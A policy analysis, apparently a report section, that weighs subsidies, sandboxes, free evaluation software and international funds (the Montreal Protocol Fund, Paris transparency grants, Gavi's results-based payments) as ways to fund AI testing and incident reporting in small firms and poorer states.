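At fixed sites, free advice appears to work as well as an inspection that can end in a fine. The increase after consultations at changing sites is unlikely to mean that advice caused injuries, because only 42 consultations at such sites qualified for the latest year and the results vary widely from year to year. Single-year results are unreliable even at fixed sites. Foley (2022), in *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2019-2020*, found a 12.5% fall after consultations, which was not quite statistically significant.

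Employers usually request consultations themselves, so some of those firms may have been about to improve anyway. Many inspections, by contrast, follow a complaint or a serious injury, and a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will often have a better one next, whether or not an inspector comes. The studies adjust for each firm's earlier claims, which should remove part of this effect. Over five years, claims at fixed sites also fell about as much after scheduled inspections (22.7%) as after those prompted by complaints and other events (20.6%), so recovery from an unusually bad year probably does not explain most of the decline.

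The comparison also depends on the type of injury. For injuries other than muscle and joint disorders, the five-year fall at fixed sites was 20.8% after inspections and 10.7% after consultations. Washington has no specific rule on the hazards that cause muscle and joint disorders, so inspectors may give them less attention. Consultants can discuss any hazard the employer raises, which may explain why they do relatively better when those disorders are included. The same freedom would be useful in AI, where few rules specify what a small developer must test.

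Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) used a stronger method to measure the effect of inspections. They compared 409 workplaces in high-hazard industries that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that it could have chosen but did not. Injuries fell 9.4% and the cost of injury claims fell 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. Toffel told RAPS, in *'Job-Killing' Safety Regulations Not So Job-Killing, Claims Study* (2012), that the inspections "worked pretty much the way one would hope". Brad Hammock, a lawyer for employers quoted in *The evidence is in*, was unimpressed and thought it would have been a bigger story if 42 years of enforcement had had no effect.

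The Californian result supports inspections that can lead to penalties. It does not show whether confidential advice works as well, or how advice would affect firms that never asked for it. The Washington studies cannot settle these questions either, and even the newer ones exclude firms with fewer than five full-time workers, which may be the closest equivalent to a five-person AI developer.

### Relief from inspections

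The federal government also rewards small employers that act on the consultant's findings. Under the Safety and Health Achievement Recognition Program, an employer can get up to two years without scheduled inspections if it has a full consultation, corrects every hazard found, runs a working safety programme and keeps its injury rates below the industry average. Inspectors still come after a complaint or a death during that period, and the employer can apply for renewal when it ends.

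This relief costs the government little, but its value to an employer depends on the chance of an inspection. In Washington, inspectors visit about 5% of business locations a year, and about a third of those visits are scheduled. If the same rates applied elsewhere, an average employer would have a 1.6% chance of a scheduled inspection in a given year. If an inspection cost $10,000 in time and fines, avoiding it would be worth about $160 a year. The relief would be worth more in dangerous industries, which inspectors visit more often, and some employers may value public recognition more than the relief.

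Like relief from fines, this would mean little to most small AI developers. It could attract those that sell high-risk systems in the EU, if authorities there actually carry out checks.

### When the support ends

The federal grants to the medical centres were due to run out by January 2016. Twenty-two of the centres, or 36%, had secured money to continue. Many planned to charge for the same services, although their staff expected that most practices could not or would not pay. Experienced advisers were already leaving for hospitals and software companies. Staff also feared that practices would stop at the first stage of meaningful use, because the later stages demanded more and many doctors could not manage them alone.

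Small farmers in Kenya had a similar problem with GlobalGAP, a food-safety standard that European supermarkets created as EurepGAP. To sell to those supermarkets, vegetable growers needed safe pesticide stores, washing facilities, written records and regular audits. Donors and exporters helped pay for training, equipment and certification, and farmers could join a group and share one certificate. Graffham, Karehu and MacGregor (2007) found in *Impact of EurepGAP on small-scale vegetable growers in Kenya* that more than half of the growers in the exporters' schemes had withdrawn or been dropped.

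Many growers who left had learned how to meet the standard but could not do so profitably. Audits and record-keeping cost money every year, while certified vegetables often sold for no more than uncertified ones. Exporters could also reduce costs by buying from a few large farms instead of supervising hundreds of small ones, so some growers lost their place whether or not they wanted to continue.

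When farmers share a certificate, those who leave raise the cost for the rest, which can lead more to leave. Suppose that 20 farmers split an annual audit bill of $2,000, so each pays $100. If ten leave after the donor does, each remaining farmer's share doubles to $200, and some of them may then leave too. Small AI developers that shared an evaluator would run the same risk.

In Kenya, training gave farmers a skill but no lasting reason to use it. The effects of training in drug-reaction reporting also faded, although in that case the lectures and reminders had stopped. AI tests also need repeating, so a provider that pays for the first evaluation should already know who will pay for later ones. A customer that insists on recent test results could give an organisation a lasting reason to continue, as the supermarkets did for the growers who found certification worthwhile.

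### Supervised testing in sandboxes

In 2016, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox where admitted companies could test new financial products on a limited number of real customers under its supervision. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, compared with similar companies that had not entered, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. The benefit was greater for smaller and younger companies.

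The researchers could compare early entrants with companies that joined later. Both groups had passed the regulator's selection, so it is less likely that the sandbox merely attracted better companies. One likely explanation for the extra money is that investors knew less about small, young companies and the regulator's attention reassured them.

This gives a developer a private benefit unrelated to finding faults. A start-up that would otherwise have raised $1 million might raise $1.15 million, and the extra $150,000 would more than cover the $60,000 evaluation in the earlier example. Capital is not profit, but it would ease the cash shortage that keeps many small developers from testing. However, the study measured funding, not safety. Investors may have treated admission as a seal of approval without knowing the test results, so the study is not evidence that companies repaired more faults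 or that customers lost less money.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one similar sandbox for AI in operation by August 2026, alone or jointly with others. Small companies based in the EU, or with a branch there, get priority if they meet the conditions for entry, and normally pay nothing. The company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority then advises on the risks and how to meet the Act's requirements. Afterwards the company receives a report that it can use to show compliance, which could shorten its conformity assessment.

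Participants that follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith do not face fines for breaking the Act during the test, but they remain liable for any harm to other people. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. A developer in the sandbox shows its faults to the body that could otherwise punish it, unlike a pilot who reports to NASA. Some developers will accept this in return for the protection and free advice.

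Sandboxes can also help only a few companies at a time, because officials have to study each product. Spain, which set up a pilot before the deadline, selected 12 projects in 2025. An authority with so few places could help more companies by choosing projects whose problems are widely shared and publishing what it learns. For example, supervising a bilingual medical chatbot could produce a method for testing the doses it gives, which other developers could copy.

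Singapore has no general AI law from which to offer relief, so it took a different approach. In its Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, the government and the AI Verify Foundation matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot then became a continuing assurance sandbox. Participants found that the right tests depended on how they used the system, and that they rarely had suitable test data ready. Several of the organisations were banks, hospitals and other large bodies, so the pilot is better evidence of the work involved than of whether a small firm could afford it.

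### Free evaluation software

Inspect is open-source software for testing AI models that the UK's AI safety institute, now the AI Security Institute, released in 2024. To build a test, the user supplies a set of questions with the expected answers. A solver puts each question to the model, and can let it use tools or work through several steps. A scorer then marks the result. Inspect works with commercial models and with models that developers run on their own machines. It records each exchange, so the developer can see where the model went wrong.

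Outside contributors have added ready-made tests to Inspect, including Cybench. Inspect can also run an agent's commands inside an isolated environment, so a small developer doesn't have to build one. The developer must still configure the isolation properly and check that it works.

Singapore's AI Verify combines technical tests, for qualities such as fairness and robustness, with a checklist of how the company manages its system. A companion tool, Moonshot, runs benchmarks and red teaming on language models. Companies can run both on their own computers, so they do not have to show anyone the results. This makes the tools less threatening than a sandbox, but the government learns the results only if a company chooses to share them.

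Anyone can download these tools without saying why, so the number of downloads is a poor measure of adoption. Some users are large laboratories that would otherwise have built their own software, and others never finish a test.

Even a developer that finishes a test saves only part of the cost. The table breaks down the cost of the earlier $60,000 evaluation of a medical chatbot, using illustrative figures. The last column shows the costs when a visiting expert brings questions prepared for similar products and helps interpret the results.

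| Task | No help | Free software | Free software and an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build or set up the software | $12,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Pay for computing | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Write questions and check the correct doses | $25,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Run the test and interpret the results | $20,000 | $20,000 | $7,000 |
| Total cost to the developer | $60,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |

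This developer gets $20,000 of private benefit from the evaluation, so with free software alone the developer would still lose $30,000. With the expert's help, it breaks even if it has no duty to report its findings. Without legal protection, such a duty would add $41,000 in costs, which neither the software nor the expert would reduce.

The provider has to pay for the expert's time, but it can use the same dose questions for many clinics. A provider that spends $60,000 preparing the questions and uses them with 20 developers pays $3,000 per developer, plus the cost of the visits. Cash grants don't provide this saving if each developer uses its grant to write its own questions. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* describes the Regional Extension Centers as a useful precedent for helping American healthcare providers adopt AI safely. Similar centres could supply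 shared tests and staff who know the local clinics.

Fixing faults also costs money. If the chatbot gave wrong doses because of the developer's own instructions, an adviser might help to correct those instructions in an afternoon. If the fault comes from the underlying model, the developer may have to withdraw the product, or add a separate dose check or switch models and then test again. A provider that budgets only for the first test may leave the developer with a documented fault it cannot afford to fix.

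## Aid that pays states the extra cost of complying

A government that promises to test AI systems or collect incident reports takes on extra costs, which richer states can pay. The best-known precedent is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. Since 1991, the fund has helped developing countries meet their treaty obligations through project investments, technical guidance and capacity building.

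The treaty promises to cover these countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the difference between what a country spends to comply and what it would have spent anyway. Donors and recipients have to negotiate what counts, because nobody can observe what the country would have done without the treaty.

### How the Fund paid China to stop making CFCs

China stayed out of the original 1987 treaty, which offered no dedicated money. It joined in 1991, a year after members agreed to create the Fund. Like other developing countries with low consumption per person, it got later deadlines. Rich countries had to stop producing and consuming chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1996, with a few exemptions. Developing countries had to freeze consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010. By then, companies in rich countries had already developed and tested substitutes.

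Suppose that a Chinese factory uses 50 tonnes of CFC-11 a year to make rigid insulating foam. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment | $600,000 |
| Part of the equipment that only increases output | −$100,000 |
| Higher price of the new chemical, $60,000 a year for two years | +$120,000 |
| Savings from needing less of it, $10,000 a year for two years | −$20,000 |
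| Incremental cost | $600,000 |
| Share of an owner from a rich country, 25% | −$150,000 |
| Eligible cost | $450,000 |

The eligible cost is $9 per kilogram of CFC-11. In the 1990s the Fund paid at most $7.83 per kilogram for rigid foam, so the grant would be $391,500 and the owners would have to pay the rest.

These deductions stop the Fund from paying for modernisation the owners wanted anyway, but they depend on owners answering honestly. An owner who planned to replace old machines next year has a reason to claim they would have lasted another ten years. The price limit caps how much such an owner can gain by exaggerating.

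Going through thousands of factories this way was slow, so the Fund shifted to agreements that covered a whole industry. In 1999 it promised China $150 million over about ten years to shut down its CFC production, and in 2001 about $54 million to end the use of CFC-11 in foam.

An Executive Committee of seven members from donor countries and seven from developing countries approves the money. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can outvote the other. The committee meets twice a year, and many of its grants are small. At one recent meeting, a single UN agency won approval for 43 projects in 22 countries, at a total cost of $14 million, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*.

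China received its money in yearly instalments. The World Bank, which managed the production agreement, arranged independent checks of the plants' output before each new payment. The Fund's later agreements typically set yearly limits and a penalty for each kilogram over them. At $10 per kilogram, a country that exceeded its limit by 20 tonnes would lose $200,000. China shut almost all of its remaining CFC plants in July 2007, two and a half years early.

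### Grants for the office that reports

The Fund also pays for a national ozone office in almost every developing country, usually a small team in the environment ministry. The staff run the import licensing system, organise training for customs officers and refrigeration technicians, and prepare applications to the Fund. They also report annual figures on production, imports and exports to the treaty's secretariat. Since 2022 the minimum grant has been $60,000 a year, which in a poor country might cover one or two officials and their running costs.

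Governments can renew these grants, so the office does not have to close when a factory project ends. In 1994 the members decided that a developing country could lose its special status, along with the later deadlines and money that came with it, if it did not report its baseline data within a year of getting its programme and office approved.

The early gap in reporting that Chayes and Chayes described had largely closed by the 2010s, when nearly all members filed their annual data, though some filed late. Elizabeth Maruma Mrema, deputy head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), credits the Fund with helping governments establish reporting systems, according to KT Press' *Rwanda PM* (2026). UNEP carries out projects for the Fund, so she is not neutral. The grants, the threat of losing them and growing experience with the forms all came at around the same time, and nobody has separated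 their effects.

### What the Fund achieved

Donors had contributed more than $4 billion by the early 2020s. According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

The Fund now spends much of its money on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the older chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners. They don't harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and a 2016 amendment agreed in Kigali requires countries to reduce them. *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) reports that the Fund has approved first-stage plans in 91 countries for $174.5 million, an average of about $1.9 million each, and that almost all countries have met their initial targets.

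The first target for most developing countries was easy. They only had to keep HFC consumption below a baseline equal to their average consumption in 2020–2022 plus 65% of their baseline for an older group of refrigerants. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call such a target shallow, and high compliance with it is weak evidence of how countries will handle the deep cuts due in the 2030s and 2040s.

Money for those cuts is getting tighter. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, made up of $360 million in new money and $335 million left over from earlier years. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives the previous three-year budget as a record $965 million. The treaty's own expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's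 *Rwanda* (2026), so the agreed sum covers 41% to 57% of it. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates complained the amount did not match real needs. But cash was probably not the only constraint, since the Fund had $335 million to carry over. Some countries may lack the staff to prepare and run projects.

### Other reasons for the treaty's success

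The treaty bars members from trading CFCs with non-members, and nearly all the producers had joined, so a country that made none of its own would have lost its supply by staying out. Substitutes also cost less than many companies had feared, and some electronics firms saved money by changing how they cleaned circuit boards. Only a handful of developing countries made CFCs, so closing plants in China and India reduced supply in dozens of countries that bought from them.

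An AI agreement would have fewer of these advantages. Thousands of developers can adapt an open-weight model once it is public, and no government can cut off the supply by closing a few factories.

Nearly every eligible country took the Fund's money, so researchers have few unfunded countries for comparison. South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates count as developing countries under the treaty but phased out CFCs without the Fund's help. They were much richer than most recipients, so their success doesn't show that poorer countries could have done the same.

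In *The Montreal Protocol Multilateral Fund* (1996), DeSombre and Kauffman called the Fund a partial success. They credited the promise of money with bringing China and India into the treaty, but found that in its early years the Fund was slow to turn donations into working projects. A 2012 evaluation that the treaty's members commissioned from the consultancy ICF was favourable but could not show what recipients would have done without the grants.

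The strongest evidence is for the Fund's effect on membership. Both countries had refused to join without money and joined once it was offered. Without them, the treaty would have left two large and growing producers free to expand. The Fund's effect on the speed of the later cuts is much harder to judge, because trade rules and cheaper substitutes also encouraged those cuts.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

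After 2010, countries reported almost no production of CFC-11. The gas breaks down slowly and at a known rate, so scientists could predict how fast its concentration in the air should fall. Old foam and refrigerators still leak some, but that leakage should decline too.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling much more slowly than predicted. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a source in the north.

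*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) then traced much of the global increase to eastern China, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and weather models that showed where the air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This rise came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile asked Chinese foam companies what they used, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

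China had filed its reports, and independent checks had confirmed that the plants in its agreement had closed. But auditors can only check plants they know about, and illegal workshops do not report to the environment ministry. After the findings became public, China increased inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

Scientists could trace the source partly because two good monitoring stations happened to be downwind of it. Much of the developing world has no such coverage. Governments discussed adding stations there at the November 2026 meeting but reached no decision. According to EcoPortal, potential hosts worried about legal liability and control over their data, so fear of exposure can discourage a state from accepting a monitoring station as well as from filing a report.

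A similar discrepancy now exists for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making another refrigerant. The atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reported emissions account for. The governments in Kigali asked scientists for more analysis and encouraged one another to share measurements, but did not require it.

An AI fund could check whether a government's incident reports are complete by comparing them with press reports, such as those the OECD collects, and with complaints to hospitals, banks and consumer agencies. These comparisons would reveal some missing incidents, but they could not provide a global total like the one that air measurements provide for CFC-11.

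### Climate reports under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement requires its members to publish a biennial transparency report on their emissions, progress towards their climate targets, and support given or received. The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. The poorest countries and small island states may report at their discretion. Any developing country that lacks the capacity to meet the full requirements may also do less, for example by covering fewer gases or making shorter projections, if it explains why. Of 66 developing countries that had reported by late 2025, 47 used these flexibility provisions, according to VTC News' *COP30 đánh dấu bước tiến lớn trong minh bạch khí hậu*.

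The money comes mainly from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund that pays part of developing countries' costs under several environmental treaties. The GEF gives grants for preparing each report and hosts the Capacity-building Initiative for Transparency, which pays for training and data systems.

*A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement* (2025) counted 86 reports from rich and poor countries by the deadline. Three weeks later there were 90, including 58 from developing countries, according to the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) notice *90 Parties Submit First Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025). The agreement has about 152 developing members, so at most 38% of them reported on time. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Countries’ First Biennial Transparency Reports Review* (2026) found that 23 of the Commonwealth's 56 members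 (41%) met the deadline, a similar share, though the group includes several rich countries.

By 5 June 2026, 91 developing countries (60%) had submitted their first Biennial Transparency Reports, according to UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026). UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from that year's climate conference, gives a total of 140 reports as of 17 November but does not separate rich countries from poor ones. Pingault and Martius (2025), in *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, found that every report still missing in February 2025 was due from a developing country. The secretariat's February 2026 count, presented in Jigme's *Transparency Outlook* (2026), included 42 reports from rich countries. If that number has not changed, about 98 developing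 countries (64%) had reported by 17 November 2026, almost two years after the deadline.

The countries with discretion account for much of the shortfall. About a third of them (27 of roughly 75) had reported by June 2026, compared with around four fifths of the other developing countries. This gap does not prove that discretion caused the delay, because the countries with the most discretion also have the fewest staff.

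By the deadline, 46 countries had submitted reports with direct support from the transparency initiative's global programme, according to UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Diverse support modalities bring rewards for climate transparency cooperation* (2025). Some received guidance on the whole report, and others only a check of the draft. But funding did not guarantee a report. By June 2025 the GEF had supported 163 reports in 111 countries and still had $92 million available, as allAfrica reported at the time. Only 67 developing countries had submitted a report by then, so at least 44 of the supported countries had not.

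### How grants for reports end up paying consultants

The secretariat's 2026 review of countries' experience found that more than 20 developing countries relied heavily on international consultants, especially to compile emissions inventories and model future emissions. Many had only a few trained officials, and some had hardly any permanent staff for the work.

The way the grants work encourages this. Suppose a ministry has a year and $200,000 to produce a report. It can hire a consultant who has already written five, or recruit two graduates who will need most of the year to learn the rules. The consultant is the safer choice if the ministry has to answer for a missing report. She requests data from other ministries, fills in the tables and delivers the report on time. When her contract ends, she takes with her most of what she learned about where the data are and which figures are unreliable.

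The ministry has to start again two years later. Developing countries also told the secretariat that GEF applications were long and complicated, and that money arrived late. Without funding between reports, a ministry may lose even the temporary staff it has trained. The funder receives a finished report either way, and cannot tell from it whether the country has adopted reporting in practice, which requires someone in the government who can produce the next one.

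A consultant's report is still useful, because other countries can use the figures and many governments said that preparing the report improved their understanding of the requirements. A small island state may never need a full-time emissions modeller. One group of countries complained that the reporting software suits large emitters and creates needless work for small islands, so simpler forms might help small islands more than extra training.

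The ozone offices avoided much of this problem because their grants pay for people who stay in their jobs between deadlines. Some climate projects do something similar. In Rwanda, the environment authority worked with the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences to train more than 50 staff in data analysis, climate modelling and emissions inventories. UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* sets the next reporting deadline at 31 December 2026. If countries with their own teams meet it more often than those that depended on consultants, funders will have better evidence for paying salaries, although the countries that kept a team may also be more committed.

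### The AI funds now on offer

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity. It would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems", according to Anews. Guterres called for common safety measures in the same speech, but he did not list safety evaluation or incident reporting among the fund's purposes. A government could still choose to test models with the engineers it trained and the computing power it rented using the money.

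The $3 billion is a target, and Anews's report of Guterres's speech includes no pledges towards it. He compared the sum to less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which suggests he hopes for private donations. The Montreal Protocol's donors, by contrast, are governments, which agree on a total every three years and divide it using a scale based on what each can pay.

Such an agreement on AI would be hard to reach now. In September 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international talks on AI must not turn into global governance (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The United States has historically been among the largest contributors to the Multilateral Fund. Without US contributions, an AI fund would have to find the money elsewhere or be much smaller.

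African governments announced a far larger sum in April 2025, when 52 countries backed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund at a summit in Kigali. They wanted it to pay for computing infrastructure, start-ups and research. Nine months later the fund was still largely a plan, according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). It had no binding formula for contributions, no public timetable and no clear structure for the council meant to oversee it. More than 20 African countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, so many of the signatories had little to contribute.

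The AI 10 Billion Initiative, a programme of the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme, began moving into implementation in October 2026, starting with five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*).

The UN proposal and the Kigali declaration aim mainly to increase the use and production of AI. They could therefore raise the number of systems that need testing without funding the tests. A donor could correct this by reserving a small share of each grant for evaluation and incident handling.

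The Multilateral Fund's payment rules might also reassure donors who worry about corruption, which News Ghana raises as a risk for the African fund. A government paid in instalments, each after an independent check, can lose or steal only one before the payments stop.

### The incremental cost of an incident desk

The Montreal Protocol first set limits on CFCs, and its Multilateral Fund then worked out what it cost to meet them. No global treaty requires states to evaluate AI systems or collect incident reports, so donors and recipients would have to agree on a minimum service before they could work out its cost. An incident desk might have to accept reports from anyone, reply within a week, pass serious cases to the responsible regulator and publish an anonymised summary every year. An evaluation unit might have to test, each year, a few AI systems that the government plans to use in hospitals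 or schools.

The illustrative figures below show the yearly calculation for a state that already has a small cybersecurity team.

| Yearly cost | Incident desk | Evaluation unit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $120,000 | $400,000 |
| Computing and software | $20,000 | $150,000 |
| Training and outside experts | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Work the state already pays for | −$50,000 | −$100,000 |
| Tests it would otherwise have bought | $0 | −$50,000 |
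| Incremental cost | $120,000 | $500,000 |

The fourth line would be the most disputed. The cybersecurity team already receives reports of computer break-ins, and some AI incidents would reach it anyway. A finance ministry that expects a grant could cut the team's budget beforehand and then claim the full $170,000 for the desk. One remedy, suggested by the Fund's price limits, is to set a standard grant for states of similar size and let each government keep what it saves.

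The desk would cost $120,000 a year, twice the minimum ozone-office grant. Funding desks in a hundred states for three years would cost $36 million, or 1.2% of the proposed UN fund. Adding an evaluation unit in each state would cost another $150 million. Many small states have too few AI developers to keep a unit busy, but they could share ten units for $15 million over the same three years.

Salaries make up most of both budgets. In the foam example, the Fund paid once for the machines and covered higher running costs for only two years, because the factory could then carry on by itself. An incident desk needs staff for as long as people use AI, so an office funded on those terms would probably close in its third year. Renewable grants like those for the ozone offices would fit better.

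A funder would also need to verify that the reporting desk works before paying each instalment. The number of reported incidents is a poor measure, because a low count could mean either that few incidents occurred or that the desk ignores its mail. The funder could submit test reports under different names and check how many the desk answered and forwarded correctly. This would cost very little, and a consultant could not fake the results with one well-written document at the end of the year.

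The incremental cost also excludes what a state could lose by disclosing failures. If a government expects to lose $5 million in investment and tourism by publishing a serious failure, a $120,000 grant will pay for the reporting desk but give the government little reason to publish what the staff find.

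## Paying states for the results and outbreaks they report

A grant for an incident desk pays for staff and software whether or not the desk does useful work. Results-based payment avoids this because the funder pays after the result is achieved, usually a fixed sum for each unit, such as each child vaccinated. The recipient decides how to achieve the result and keeps any money it saves, so the funder does not have to examine the recipient's budget.

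The weakness of paying for results is that the recipient usually produces the number that determines its payment. A government can raise that number by doing more work or by exaggerating what it did, and exaggerating is often easier. The ozone fund paid instalments only after independent checks of factory output, but injections in thousands of village clinics are much harder to check.

### Gavi's payment for each vaccinated child

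Gavi, an international partnership founded in 2000, helps poor countries vaccinate children. One of its first programmes gave governments start-up money for two years, then paid them $20 for each additional child reported to have had a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Governments could spend the reward as they liked, according to D+C's *Performance-based aid*.

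The count came from governments' own records, in which clinics tally doses and health ministries add up the tallies. Gavi says its board chose these records because they were timely and because it wanted to strengthen national data systems rather than build a parallel one. Gavi also commissioned audits. *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage* (Pond, Bekele and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 2001 and 2005, auditors in 20 of 47 countries found no clinic records for at least a fifth of the reported doses.

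*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared the official figures with household surveys, in which interviewers look at a child's vaccination card or ask the family. The programme's 51 governments had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children by 2006, but the surveys implied 7.4 million (uncertainty interval 5.7 to 9.2 million). At $20 a child, Gavi should have paid about $150 million based on the survey estimate, but it had paid $290 million.

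Lim and colleagues found that six countries overstated their increase by a factor of four, ten by a factor of more than two, and 23 by a factor of less than two, while eight understated it. Niger and Mali reported vaccinating almost every child, but the share in surveys was closer to half.

### Did the payment cause the exaggeration?

Official figures had exceeded survey figures long before Gavi existed, so the gap alone does not show that the payments caused it. Lim and colleagues therefore measured the gap for each country and year. After controlling for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries in the same year, they found that the gap was significantly wider when a country was in the payment programme.

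Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, reached the same conclusion for Africa. They estimate that the payments led 41 African countries to overstate their vaccination rates by 5%, according to a summary in the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*. That is much less than the near-doubling in Lim and colleagues' totals, partly because it is measured against overall coverage rather than the increase in coverage. If a country raises its true coverage from 60% to 66% but reports 70%, it overstates coverage by 6% and the increase by 67%.

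Gavi disputed the $140 million figure, objecting that Lim and colleagues had counted start-up grants as rewards, included two countries that never received a reward, and filled gaps in the surveys with modelled data. It estimated that it might have overpaid by $30 million to $40 million in eight countries. But Gavi had an interest in a low number, and it used estimates by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN children's fund UNICEF, which rely partly on official figures.

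In Ethiopia, a 2006 survey roughly agreed with the government's figures for vaccination coverage, so WHO and UNICEF accepted the later ones until the next survey. Those figures rose steadily for six years, and Gavi paid $13.96 million for the increases. The new survey then put coverage in 2010 at 36%, when the government had reported 86%.

But surveys can be wrong too. Another survey a year later, with a larger sample and more written records, found that Ethiopia's coverage was 60%. For 595 children in that survey, Pond and colleagues compared what the family remembered with the clinic's register. The registers showed that 77.6% had received the third dose, but families remembered it for only 47.4%. Lim and colleagues may therefore have overestimated the number of missing vaccinations. Forgetting doesn't explain as well why the gap widened when payments began, since families also forgot doses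 before then.

In more recent data, official figures exceed surveys by about as much for other vaccines as for the one tied to the payment. Much of the exaggeration must therefore have other causes. The payment probably made an existing problem worse, but it is still uncertain by how much.

Governments could also earn more by inflating the count than by vaccinating children. *GAVI Immunization Services Support Funding*, an evaluation of the first five years, estimated that reaching one more child cost about $23 where coverage was lowest and $53 where it had reached 80%. At 80% coverage, a government would therefore lose $33 on each additional child it vaccinated, even after collecting the $20 reward, but it could collect the same $20 for a falsely reported child at almost no cost. Governments do have other reasons to vaccinate children.

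Sandefur and Glassman describe a second kind of misreporting, in which local staff mislead their own government, so ministers may not know that the figures are false. When African countries abolished school fees and began paying schools for each pupil, the gap between official and surveyed enrolment grew by about 10 percentage points. Ethiopian health officials told Pond and colleagues that local workers over-reported to win recognition and promotion. An AI funder that checks only the national office would miss false reports from the hospitals and police stations that send it data.

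### Real gains behind the inflated count

Surveys are a fairer test of whether Gavi's money achieved anything, because families have nothing to gain by telling an interviewer that their child is vaccinated. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* (Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon, 2019) compares the rise in vaccination rates after 2000 in 51 countries that were always eligible for Gavi's support with the rise in 37 somewhat richer countries that never were.

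In WHO and UNICEF figures, third-dose coverage rose 12.02 percentage points. Jaupart and colleagues found a gain of 8.23 points (95% confidence interval 2.46 to 14.01) when they used household surveys instead. The smaller gain is consistent with inflated official counts, but the two estimates overlap and cover different sets of surveys and countries. Measles vaccination rose 11.16 points in the surveys.

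These gains came from all of Gavi's support, including free vaccines, so the effect of the $20 payments can't be separated out. The eligible countries were also poorer and may have been catching up anyway. An earlier study of countries close to Gavi's income limit found mostly insignificant effects, which Jaupart and colleagues attribute to its small sample. Still, surveys indicate that more children were vaccinated, even though governments exaggerated how many, so a payment can improve a practice while making reports of it less accurate.

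### Audits and new rules

Gavi suspended the payments after the 2008 study and asked outside experts to review its data. It lifted the suspension in March 2009 for all but seven countries, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI releases update on Immunisation Services Support (ISS)* (2009). The experts advised Gavi to calculate rewards from WHO and UNICEF estimates, and to base the rewards on both the number and the share of children vaccinated.

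The share matters because a country with a growing population can earn rewards without any improvement. Suppose a country has a million infants and vaccinates 60% of them. If the number of infants grows by 3%, the same 60% yields 18,000 more vaccinated children and a reward of $360,000. *Performance Based Financing*, a 2010 paper by Gavi's staff for its board, cites an evaluation that found that growth in the number of infants was the strongest predictor of which countries received rewards.

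The same paper proposed a new scheme with a fixed annual payment and a bonus for every five-point rise in coverage. A country that fell back below a level it had been rewarded for would lose the next year's fixed payment. The scheme would use WHO and UNICEF estimates of coverage, which differed greatly from some countries' own reports. Chad, for example, reported 75% coverage for 2009, but WHO and UNICEF estimated 23%.

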